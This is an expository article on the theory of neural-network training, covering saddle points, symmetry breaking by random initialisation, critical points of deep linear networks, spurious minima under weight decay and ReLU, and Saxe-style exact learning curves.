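# How random weights, saddle points and deep linear networks help explain the training of deep networks

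## Loss surfaces, saddle points and random starting weights

A deep neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers train it by gradient descent. They set the weights to random values, measure how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples, and repeatedly change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No general theorem guarantees that the error will become small, but it usually does. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have tried to explain why, partly by studying simpler problems that they can solve: networks with their nonlinear parts removed, the random matrices that make up an untrained network, and random functions that stand in for the error.

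### Networks and their loss

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights between two neighbouring layers form a matrix, and the depth L of a network is the number of these matrices. Neurons between the input and the output are hidden units, for which the training examples specify no correct values.

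The loss is a single number that measures the error over all the training examples, often as half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets. Since the examples stay fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. Treating the weights as a position and the loss as a height gives the loss surface, or loss landscape. With two weights, it is an ordinary surface over a plane, but for a large language model the position has hundreds of billions of coordinates.

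The gradient is the list of slopes of this surface, one for each weight. Gradient descent subtracts it from the weights after multiplying it by a small number η, the learning rate:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this process is secret. Researchers can write down the network, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. What makes theory hard is the complexity of the interaction. Theorists often simplify by letting the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the steps merge into a continuous path called gradient flow, which they can study with differential equations. Real training takes finite steps, and results about gradient flow carry over to it with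 some error. Low training loss is also a separate matter from good performance on new data, and the theory here is mostly about the former.

### Critical points

Gradient descent stops only at critical points, the settings of the weights where the gradient is zero. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature along one direction, positive where the surface bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a local maximum if all are negative. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along x and falls along y. The index of a critical point is the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, so this saddle has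 index one half and a minimum has index zero.

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that is higher than the global minimum, the lowest point of all. Such a local minimum is called spurious. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates local minima with the function x cos(πx) between −1 and 2, which has a local minimum near x = −0.3, at a height of about −0.18, and its global minimum near x = 1.1, at about −1.05. Descent from x = 0 moves left and ends at the spurious minimum.

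Zero eigenvalues complicate the classification. The Hessian can't distinguish x³ from x⁴ at x = 0, where both have a second derivative of zero, even though x⁴ has its minimum there and x³ keeps decreasing to the left. Theorists therefore separate strict saddles, whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, from degenerate saddles, whose Hessian has none. At a degenerate saddle, the downward direction can be found only from higher derivatives. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, call degenerate saddles "non-strict" and warn that descent may slow so much near them that training stops too early.

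### The puzzle

None of this would matter if the loss surface were convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never runs below the surface. Every local minimum of a convex surface is global. The surface is convex and bowl-shaped for a network with linear outputs, no hidden units and a squared-error loss, but adding hidden units makes it non-convex. Finding the global minimum is then NP-hard even for some simple networks, as Wendin and Altafini recall, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

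Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) looked for local minima in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. One of their test problems was exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They trained small networks on it hundreds of times, and two runs got stuck. Both networks had two hidden units and ended in the same local minimum, giving the right answer for two of the four input patterns and an output of 0.5 for the other two. Further training increased the weights without improving the answers. On binary addition, they could find local minima reliably. In a companion article, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), they reported finding poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They explained this by arguing that a few extra connections add dimensions to the loss surface,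 which provide paths around the barriers.

They drew that conclusion from toy problems and said they did not know how common such minima were. Results from larger networks over the past forty years have mostly supported it. Gradient descent still typically reaches a small loss, and researchers are studying why.

### Why the start is random

One part of the recipe does have a simple explanation. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, and leave out the activation functions. Call the weights into the two units w₁ and w₂, and the weights out of them w₃ and w₄. If the network should multiply its input by σ, its remaining error is e = σ − w₁w₃ − w₂w₄, and Wendin and Altafini give the equations of gradient flow, with a dash for the rate of change:

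w₁′ = w₃e, w₂′ = w₄e, w₃′ = w₁e, w₄′ = w₂e.

Subtracting the weight equations in pairs shows that w₁ − w₂ changes at the rate (w₃ − w₄)e, and w₃ − w₄ changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)e. If both differences are zero at the start, they stay zero, so the two units remain equal. This also holds with activation functions, because two units with the same incoming weights produce the same output, and if their outgoing weights match too, they receive the same error signal.

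Such a network has two hidden units but behaves as if it had one. In the extreme case, every weight starts at zero, and a hidden layer of any width behaves like a single neuron, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). Rumelhart and colleagues encountered the problem in 1986 and avoided it by starting with small random weights "to break symmetry". In one experiment they drew the weights uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. Today the weights are usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose spread shrinks as the layers get wider.

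People who build large models still run into this problem. Some training methods save computation by starting with a narrow network and widening it partway through. Copying existing units is the smoothest way to widen it, since the loss doesn't jump, but *SPARKLING* (2026) shows that the copies receive identical gradients. Even AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, keeps the copies identical if its internal records for them start out the same. Numerical noise from the hardware eventually separates identical units, but it is unreliable. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) trained a network with no other source of difference between units, and in several runs they separated too slowly for the network to recover within 200 passes through the data.

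Random starting weights make hidden units differ, but that does not explain why gradient descent from those weights avoids bad minima. To study this question, theorists want the smallest network in which it still arises.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activation functions. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x.

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a deep linear network can compute nothing that ordinary linear regression can't. But training adjusts the matrices separately, and the loss is generally not convex in them. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) proves this by considering the point where all the matrices are zero. If there are two or more matrices, changing any one of them leaves the product at zero, so the gradient there is zero. On a convex surface, a point with zero gradient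 is a global minimum. The loss surface therefore can't be convex unless outputting zero for every input gives the lowest possible loss.

This makes the linear network a useful control. If a behaviour of real networks also appears in a linear one, activation functions needn't be its cause, and *Position* (2025) uses this argument for solving linear models first. Simon and colleagues list several shared behaviours, including a loss surface dominated by saddle points. But a linear network fits complicated data badly at any depth, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli cautioned in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that the match they saw between linear and nonlinear networks on one task was likely to depend on the problem.

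The input-output correlation matrix contains what a linear network has to learn. It is the sum over all examples of the target vector times the transposed input vector. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value s. The matrix maps the input direction to the output direction, scaled by s.

Suppose two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have targets (2, 1) and (1, 2). The correlation matrix then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which has the same direction and is three times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), unchanged. The matrix therefore has two modes, one with s = 3 and one with s = 1. Input and output directions are the same here because the matrix is symmetric, but they usually differ. The mode strength u measures how much of a mode the network's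 weights have learned so far, and learning ends at u = s.

The example also shows how identical hidden units limit the network. If the network has two hidden units with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, the product W₂W₁ can represent only one mode. At best this is the mode with s = 3, so the loss, half the sum of squared errors, cannot fall below ½ × 1² = 0.5 however long training lasts. Two units that start with different weights can reduce the loss to zero.

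### The two-weight example

Shrink the network further, to one input, one hidden unit and one output, with a target of 1. Two weights remain, v and w, and the loss is

ℓ(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) uses this as its opening example, which is small enough to work through completely.

The slope in v is −(1 − vw)w and the slope in w is −(1 − vw)v. Both are zero only at the origin, v = w = 0, and on the curve vw = 1. The loss is zero everywhere on the curve, so each of its points is a global minimum. The surface is not convex, because the loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the origin, which is midway between them.

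The second derivatives are w² in v, v² in w, and 2vw − 1 for the mixed term. At the origin the Hessian has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are −1, along the direction (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1), so the origin is a strict saddle. A step from there to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.490, and a step to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.510. On the curve vw = 1 the eigenvalues are 0 along the curve, because the loss doesn't change in that direction, and v² + w² across it. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so minima with the same loss can have very different curvature.

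Under gradient flow the weights obey v′ = w(1 − vw) and w′ = v(1 − vw). The rate of change of v² − w² is then 2vw(1 − vw) − 2vw(1 − vw) = 0, so v² − w² keeps its starting value and the path follows a hyperbola. Gradient descent with a finite learning rate η multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²(1 − vw)² at each step, so at η = 0.01 it shrinks by about one part in ten thousand per step near the origin. Cohen and Razin prove a matrix version of this law for deep linear networks of any depth.

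This determines where each run ends. Let c be the starting value of v² − w². At a minimum, w = 1/v, so v² − w² = c gives v² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)). A start at (2, 0.1) leads to about (2.06, 0.49), and a start at (0.2, 0.1) leads to about (1.01, 0.99). The signs of the starting weights also matter, but when both are positive, c alone determines the minimum. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) also gives this result for a general positive target. A start with opposite signs can still reach a minimum. From (0.5, −0.3), where the loss is 0.66, higher than at the saddle, the path crosses w = 0 at v = 0.4 and goes on to about (1.04, 0.96).

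Gradient flow fails only if it starts exactly on the line w = −v, because from there it runs straight into the origin and stays. A random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on that line, but it can land close to the origin. Both slopes are tiny there, so the loss hardly falls for a while. This period of slow progress is called a plateau.

The equations for two weights also apply to larger networks. Saxe and colleagues showed that every mode of a linear network with two weight matrices follows them, with s in place of 1, if the starting weights line up suitably with the data. Adding a third layer with weight z changes the loss to ½(1 − vwz)². All its second derivatives at the origin are zero, so the strict saddle there becomes degenerate.

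### Where randomness enters

Nobody can map the surface like this for a network with billions of weights, so theorists use randomness instead, in three ways. First, random starting weights let them draw conclusions about paths. If the bad starts form a set as thin as the line w = −v, a random draw will miss it, although that alone doesn't limit how long the descent takes. Second, random-matrix theory describes the untrained network, whose weight matrices really are random. Its calculations of how signals grow or shrink as they pass through these matrices therefore apply to real networks at the first step, and less securely as training changes the weights. Third, theorists replace the loss with a function drawn at random from some family, in thousands of dimensions, and compute what its critical points are typically like. Measurements are needed to tell whether the loss of a network trained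 on photographs or text has critical points of that sort.

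## What has been proved about local minima and saddle points

Mathematicians can describe every critical point of a deep linear network's squared-error loss exactly, without replacing the loss with a random function. Each one is either a global minimum or a saddle point, so the loss has no spurious local minima. The proofs require a linear network and a loss with no terms besides the error. Adding either weight decay or nonlinear activation functions, both common in practice, can create spurious local minima.

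### From one hidden layer to any depth

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved the first case in *Neural networks and principal component analysis* (1989). Their linear network had one hidden layer, and so two weight matrices, with as many outputs as inputs and fewer hidden units. An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, has this shape. Baldi and Hornik showed that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared error is global. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks but did not prove it.

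Kawaguchi (2016) proved the conjecture 27 years later in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* and dropped the restrictions on layer widths. At any depth and with any widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The remaining conditions concern only the data: there must be no more outputs than inputs, no input coordinate may be a linear combination of the others, the input-output correlation matrix must have full rank, and the eigenvalues of one further matrix (in the example below, the squared singular values) must all differ. Exact ties and dependencies are rare in noisy measurements, so data sets with more examples than input coordinates usually meet these conditions. With fewer examples than input coordinates, the second condition always fails.

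### What a critical point looks like

Take the target from the previous section again, with its two modes at s = 3 and s = 1, and call its correlation matrix M. Let P be the product of the network's weight matrices and let E = M − P be the part still missing. The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of E. Setting its derivatives in the first and last weight matrices to zero gives

(W_L ⋯ W₂)ᵀE = 0 and E(W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ = 0,

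where ᵀ marks the transpose. Multiplying the left-hand equation by W₁ᵀ from the left turns it into PᵀE = 0, and multiplying the right-hand one by W_Lᵀ from the right turns it into EPᵀ = 0. So the columns of P are perpendicular to the columns of E, and the rows of P are perpendicular to the rows of E. P and E add up to M and have no direction in common, which means that the modes of M are simply the modes of P and the modes of E put together. Each mode sits in P at full strength or is absent from it. At a critical point the mode strength u is 0 or s, never anything in between.

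That leaves four possible losses for this target. Wendin and Altafini's survey gives the loss as half the sum of the squared singular values of the missing modes. If the network has learned nothing, the loss is ½(3² + 1²) = 5. With only the weak mode it is 4.5, with only the strong mode 0.5, and with both it is 0. A target with ten outputs and ten different singular values has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of learned and missing modes. Infinitely many weight settings produce each combination, because doubling one weight matrix and halving the next leaves the product unchanged.

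The same pattern holds when the inputs are correlated. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) show in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* that the product at any critical point is the ordinary least-squares solution projected onto some of the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data. The eigenvalues of that matrix replace the squared singular values.

The width of the hidden layers determines which of the four losses is the global minimum. If a hidden layer has only one unit, the product of the weight matrices can contain only one mode, as with the identical units of the previous section, and the global minimum is 0.5.

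Now suppose that this narrow network, with two weight matrices, has learned the wrong mode and sits at 4.5. Turn the direction of its output weights by an angle θ, away from the weak mode's (1, −1) and towards the strong mode's (1, 1), and refit the incoming weights at each angle. The loss becomes

4.5 − 4 sin²θ.

The slope is zero at the critical point θ = 0, but the loss curves downwards. It is 4.38 after 10 degrees, 3.5 after 30 and 0.5 after 90. The factor 4 is half the difference between the squared singular values, ½(9 − 1). Whenever a network represents a weaker mode but not a stronger one, this kind of rotation lowers the loss, so the point can't be a minimum.

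With two hidden units, the point with loss 0.5 is also a saddle, because the second unit is unused. If that unit has small incoming and outgoing weights v and w along the weak mode, the loss is ½(1 − vw)². This is the loss in the two-weight example from the previous section, which has a saddle at the origin.

| Modes learned | Loss | One hidden layer, one unit | One hidden layer, two or more units | Two or more hidden layers, each with two or more units |
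|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | strict saddle | strict saddle | strict or degenerate saddle |
| weak only | 4.5 | strict saddle | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| strong only | 0.5 | global minimum | strict saddle | strict or degenerate saddle |
| both | 0 | out of reach | global minimum | global minimum |

### Losses other than squared error

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy or another loss that is convex in the network's outputs. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that every local minimum is global for any convex differentiable loss if the network has no bottleneck, meaning that the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input layer or all at least as wide as the output layer. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) proves the same result under the same condition. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima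 in neural networks* (2018) replaces convexity with a weaker condition, that the loss as a function of the product P has no critical points except global minima.

*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) outlines the proof. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to P. At a local minimum of the deep network, (W_L ⋯ W₂)ᵀG = 0. If the matrix (W_L ⋯ W₂)ᵀ sends no non-zero vector to zero, then G is zero and, because the loss is convex in P, P is a global minimum. Otherwise, a small change to the weights can give the matrix this property without changing the loss. Any point with the same loss that is close enough to a local minimum is also a local minimum, so the argument applies to the new weights.

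A small example shows why the width condition matters. Suppose a network with one hidden unit learns the targets (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the modes have strengths 1 and 0.9. Under squared error, the network that holds only the weaker mode is at a saddle, as before. If the squared error counts double wherever the target is 0, this saddle becomes a local minimum, because rotating towards the stronger mode produces errors in those places that add more to the loss than the rotation removes. The loss there is 0.5, although the stronger mode alone gives 0.405. With two hidden units, the network has no bottleneck and the spurious minimum disappears.

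*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* shows that spurious minima can appear, even without a bottleneck, when the loss is convex but not differentiable everywhere.

### Strict and degenerate saddles

Kawaguchi also found that every saddle is strict in linear networks with one hidden layer, but that some are degenerate in networks with two or more. The simplest example is the point where all weights are zero. Degenerate saddles complicated the proof, so Kawaguchi used a version of the nudging argument, moving the weights by arbitrarily small amounts at constant loss until second derivatives could classify the point.

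A degenerate saddle and a strict one can compute the same function. Consider a network with three weight matrices and two units in each hidden layer. Written in terms of the two modes, each matrix is diagonal, with one entry per mode. The strong mode's entry is 1.44 in all three matrices, giving a product of about 3, and the weak mode's entry is 0 in all three. The loss is 0.5. As the weak mode's three entries vary, the loss is the previous section's ½(1 − vwz)², so the saddle is degenerate. Changing the weak mode's entry in the middle matrix from 0 to 1 leaves the product and the loss unchanged, but the loss as the other two entries vary is now ½(1 − vz)², so the saddle is strict. Moving v and z to 0.1 then lowers the loss by about 0.01, whereas moving all three entries to 0.1 at the degenerate saddle lowers it by only about 0.001.

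Achour and colleagues turned this into an exact test for squared error at any depth. Let r be the number of modes in the product, and suppose r is smaller than the width of the narrowest layer. If the network holds anything other than the r strongest modes, the saddle is strict, because a rotation is available. If it holds the r strongest, the test uses a loop formed by the weight matrices and the correlation matrix. Removing any two weight matrices from the loop leaves two blocks. The saddle is degenerate exactly when, whichever two are removed, at least one block has rank r and so has no room for another mode. Three weight matrices of rank r are enough to guarantee this, since removing two always leaves the third.

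For the target with s = 3 and s = 1, degenerate saddles therefore occur at losses of 5 and 0.5 but never at 4.5. A run that stalls at one of these saddles has found the best possible fit for the number of modes it has learned.

In November 2026, Lejay and colleagues gave the proof with the weakest assumptions. They assume only that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others. The proof covers any target, including those with tied singular values, which the earlier conditions exclude. From any critical point that isn't a global minimum, they construct a path to a global minimum along which the loss decreases, without using the Hessian. The path first rotates the network's existing modes towards the strongest ones, then scales up the missing modes from zero.

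### Weight decay

Engineers commonly train networks with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018) points out that almost all existing theorems on deep linear networks assume that this penalty is zero. But in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) showed that with weight decay and at least two hidden layers, the point where all weights are zero is a local minimum whatever the data. At that point, the network outputs zero for every input.

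The two-weight example shows why a single hidden layer is different. With the penalty ½γ(v² + w²) added to the loss ½(1 − vw)², the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues γ − 1 and γ + 1, so the origin remains a saddle as long as γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, moving away from the origin adds more penalty than it removes from the original loss, so the origin is the global minimum. Ziyin and colleagues prove the general version for networks with one output.

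With a third weight, the loss is

½(1 − vwz)² + ½γ(v² + w² + z²).

At the origin only the penalty now contributes to the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are all γ, so the origin is a local minimum however small γ is. At γ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 at the origin and about 0.145 at v = w = z = 0.964. A low ridge lies between these two points, with a loss of 0.5005 where all three weights are about 0.1. If the three weights start equal and below their value at the ridge, gradient flow shrinks them to zero. If they start equal and above it, gradient flow takes them to 0.964.

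So a small γ makes the trap small, but depth makes it larger. In a chain of L equal weights, one per layer, the ridge lies at about γ^(1/(L − 2)). For γ = 0.001, this is 0.001 with three weights and 0.42 with ten. Ziyin and colleagues derive the same dependence on depth for wider layers, where the radius also shrinks with width and grows as the correlation between inputs and targets weakens.

They then tested the prediction on nonlinear networks with two hidden layers, 32 units wide, starting from standard random weights. When inputs and targets were only weakly correlated, the networks stayed stuck at the zero solution, while linear regression on the same data did not. The performance of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, also fell to that of a model that has learned nothing, as their theory predicts for a deep network under excessive weight decay. These failures come from weak signals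 and strong penalties, so they don't imply that ordinary training runs end at zero. But they do mean that theorems that assume no weight decay can't by themselves explain why networks trained with it succeed.

### Activation functions

Kawaguchi extended the result to networks with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A path through the network is active when all its units are on. The proof assumes that every path has the same probability of being active, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the nonlinear network into a linear one. In a real network the inputs and weights determine which units are on, so the result explains little about practical training.

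Without the assumption, spurious minima are easy to build. For example, two ReLU units can perfectly fit the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with the targets 1, 0 and 1 by computing max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But if both units compute max(0, x + 2), with outgoing weights of 0 and an output bias of ⅔, the network outputs ⅔ for every input, and the loss is ½(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = ⅓. Both units are positive on all three inputs and stay positive under any small change of the weights, so near this point the network's outputs on the data always lie on a straight line. No straight line fits these targets with a loss below ⅓, so the point is a local minimum, although the global minimum has a loss of 0.

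*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, by Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, extends this kind of construction to a general result that depends little on the architecture. Ziyin and colleagues note that it mainly requires that a linear model cannot fit the data perfectly, which is true of almost any interesting data set.

In *Spurious local minima are common in two-layer ReLU neural networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied a network trained to match the outputs of another network of the same size on Gaussian inputs. The target network had k ReLU units, whose weight vectors were perpendicular and of length one. The trained network could copy the target exactly, but they gave a computer-assisted proof that its loss has spurious local minima for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in such minima, and more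 often as the networks grew.

They also found that these failures were much rarer when the trained network had a few more units than the target network, which fits what Rumelhart and colleagues saw in 1986. But extra width does not remove every bad minimum. In the example with three inputs, a thousand units that all compute max(0, x + 2) are stuck at a bad minimum just as two are. Ding, Li and Sun proved more generally, in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019), that such minima can exist at any width for a broad class of activation functions.

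Width can still provide a path out of a bad local minimum. In the example the outgoing weights are 0, so the incoming weights can change by any amount without affecting the loss. One unit can therefore move to max(0, x) and the other to max(0, −x) while the loss stays at ⅓. The loss then falls to 0 as the outgoing weights rise from 0 to 1 and the bias drops from ⅔ to 0. Gradient descent would not find this path from the minimum, because the gradient there is zero. But the minimum lies in a flat region, and the loss can decrease from the region's edge. Theorists have proved that many kinds of wide network have such a path from every bad point. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that these proofs need extreme overparameterisation, meaning far more weights than the task requires.

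### Training time and the route

Even where a theorem rules out spurious minima, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach a global minimum. Achour and colleagues showed this by training a linear network of depth 5 on random input-output pairs with the optimiser Adam. Each run started near a saddle point, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The loss soon began to fall if the saddle was strict, but if it was degenerate, the loss typically stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data, and an observer could have mistaken the plateau for the global minimum and stopped the run.

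Achour and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent from standard random weights can take exponentially long to train a deep linear network with one unit per layer, and another proof that it takes only polynomial time if the layers are wide enough. The same theorems about critical points apply to both networks. Furman and colleagues found a similar problem in a related nonlinear network, which has no spurious minima among its smallest-weight solutions but can represent targets that gradient descent can't learn in any reasonable time.

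Gradient descent may also never come near most of the saddles. Lejay and colleagues trained linear networks with 200 hidden units from random starting weights for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment 50 times. The loss kept falling, and gradient descent reached none of the critical points above the global minimum. From other starting weights, it passes one saddle after another and slows for a long time near each. Because the critical points are the same in both cases, Cohen and Razin argue for studying the path of training directly, which can sometimes be solved exactly in linear networks.

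## Exact solutions for how deep linear networks learn

Saxe and colleagues solved the gradient flow equations for linear networks with two weight matrices, and for deeper ones in a special case. Their solution gives the strength of every mode at every moment of training. It requires specially chosen initial weights, and much of the later work has tried to remove this requirement.

### From weights to modes

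Let W₁ hold the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and W₂ the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. M is the input-output correlation matrix, as before, and Q is the input correlation matrix, the sum over all examples of the input vector times its own transpose. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, gradient flow obeys

W₁′ = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁Q) and W₂′ = (M − W₂W₁Q)W₁ᵀ.

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so a run with a learning rate of 0.001 reaches t = 1 after 1,000 steps. The equations depend on the training examples only through M and Q, so two data sets with the same M and Q produce the same training run. The equations are hard to solve because they contain products of up to three weight matrices, even though the network's output is linear in its input.

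The first assumption is that the inputs are whitened, which means that Q is the identity matrix. Engineers can often whiten the inputs beforehand, provided there are at least as many examples as input coordinates. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier example are already whitened.

The next step is a change of coordinates. For mode i, with singular value sᵢ, let aᵢ be the list of weights from its input direction to the hidden units, and bᵢ the list of weights from the hidden units to its output direction. The strength of the mode is then uᵢ = aᵢ·bᵢ. The product aᵢ·bⱼ for two different modes measures crosstalk, the amount by which the input direction of one mode drives the output direction of another, and it should be zero at the end of training. In these coordinates gradient flow becomes

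aᵢ′ = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − Σⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ,
bᵢ′ = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)aᵢ − Σⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ)aⱼ,

where the sums run over all the other modes j. Saxe and colleagues call the effect of the first term cooperation. As long as the mode is too weak, aᵢ moves towards bᵢ and bᵢ towards aᵢ, so both grow and their directions converge. The sums produce competition, because they push the weights of different modes apart until each mode uses its own direction in the space of hidden units.

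### The aligned start and the learning curve

Competition between modes makes the equations intractable, and the second assumption removes it. The assumption is that aᵢ and bᵢ start out along the same direction and that the directions for different modes are perpendicular, as in the simplest case, where each mode has its own hidden unit. All the crosstalk products are then zero, so the sums vanish. The remaining terms change only the lengths of the vectors, so the crosstalk stays at zero throughout training.

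Such a start has to match the data. Wendin and Altafini show that it isn't enough for neighbouring weight matrices to line up with each other, because gradient flow generally destroys that alignment unless the outer matrices also line up with the modes. Building an aligned start therefore requires the singular value decomposition of M, and anyone who has that already has the answer the network is supposed to learn. This makes an aligned start useful for solving the equations, but not as a practical way to train a network.

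With the modes separated, each one has two numbers left, the lengths a and b, which obey

a′ = b(s − ab) and b′ = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the two-weight example, with s in place of 1. The third assumption is that a and b start out equal, which is reasonable for small random weights. They then stay equal, and u = ab changes at the rate a′b + ab′ = (a² + b²)(s − u), which is

u′ = 2u(s − u).

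Dividing by the right-hand side and integrating from the starting strength u₀ gives the time needed to reach any strength u:

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

Solving for u gives the learning curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

The curve is a sigmoid, flat at first, then steep, then flat again as u approaches s. While u is small it grows like u₀e^(2st), so a mode with three times the singular value grows at three times the rate. A mode reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

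For the target with singular values 3 and 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the strong mode reaches half strength at t = 1.33 and the weak one at t = 3.45. If the starting strength is 0.000001, the times are 2.49 and 6.91. The smaller start delays the strong mode by 1.15 and the weak mode by 3.45, so the gap between them grows.

| Time t | Loss, starting strength 0.001 | Loss, starting strength 0.000001 |
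|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.99 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With the smaller start, the loss stays near 0.5 between t = 3 and t = 5. This is the loss at the saddle point where the network has learned the strong mode but not the weak one. With the larger start, the weak mode is already growing noticeably when the strong one finishes, so the plateau is little more than a bend in the curve.

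Linear regression on the same data has no such order. With a single weight matrix, each mode obeys u′ = s − u, so from a start near zero every mode reaches half its final strength at about t = 0.69, whatever its singular value. With two layers, a mode's strength is the product of two weights, so its growth rate depends on its current strength, and modes with different singular values are learned at different times.

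### Deeper networks

Saxe and colleagues extended the aligned start to any depth L by requiring that the output directions of each weight matrix match the input directions of the next. Each mode then has L numbers, a₁ to a_L, whose product is u. If they start out equal to some value a, then u = a^L and each of them changes at the rate a^(L−1)(s − u). The product changes L times as fast as this, multiplied by another factor of a^(L−1), which gives

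u′ = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u).

Setting L = 1 gives linear regression and L = 2 gives the sigmoid. For very deep networks the right-hand side approaches L u²(s − u).

In the formula, the factor L makes the learning time shrink towards zero as depth grows, but only if the learning rate stays fixed. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and it becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large for the curvature. At the minimum, the curvature along the direction in which all L weights grow together is L s^(2−2/L). The largest usable learning rate therefore falls roughly as 1/L, which cancels the speedup from depth.

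The remaining delay is finite, but it is small only if the modes start out strong. At a learning rate equal to one over this curvature, a network with two weight matrices needs about ln[u(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u))] steps to bring a mode from u₀ to u. An infinitely deep network needs s/u₀ − s/u more steps. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, reaching half strength takes about 7 steps with two matrices and about 1,005 with infinitely many. For u₀ = 0.1, it takes about 2 and 10 steps.

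The result about infinite depth holds u₀ fixed, and u₀ is the product of all the weights in the chain, so the result covers only networks whose individual weights start ever closer to 1 as the depth grows. With 100 weight matrices, each weight has to start at about 0.93 to give a product of 0.001. If each starts at 0.5 instead, the product is about 0.001 for ten matrices and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred.

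### Tests on digits and on a tanh network

Saxe and colleagues tested the depth prediction on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their linear networks took 784 pixel values as input, had hidden layers of 1,000 units and produced ten outputs, one per digit. They trained networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices), on 50,000 images. For each depth they tried 20 learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that trained fastest. All runs used aligned starts with u₀ = 0.001. As predicted, the number of steps needed to bring the training error below a fixed threshold levelled off as depth grew, and the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/depth.

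The experiment confirms the calculation, including the rough estimate of the best learning rate. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the aligned starting weights were chosen using the solution, and the error threshold was far higher than the error nonlinear networks achieve on these digits.

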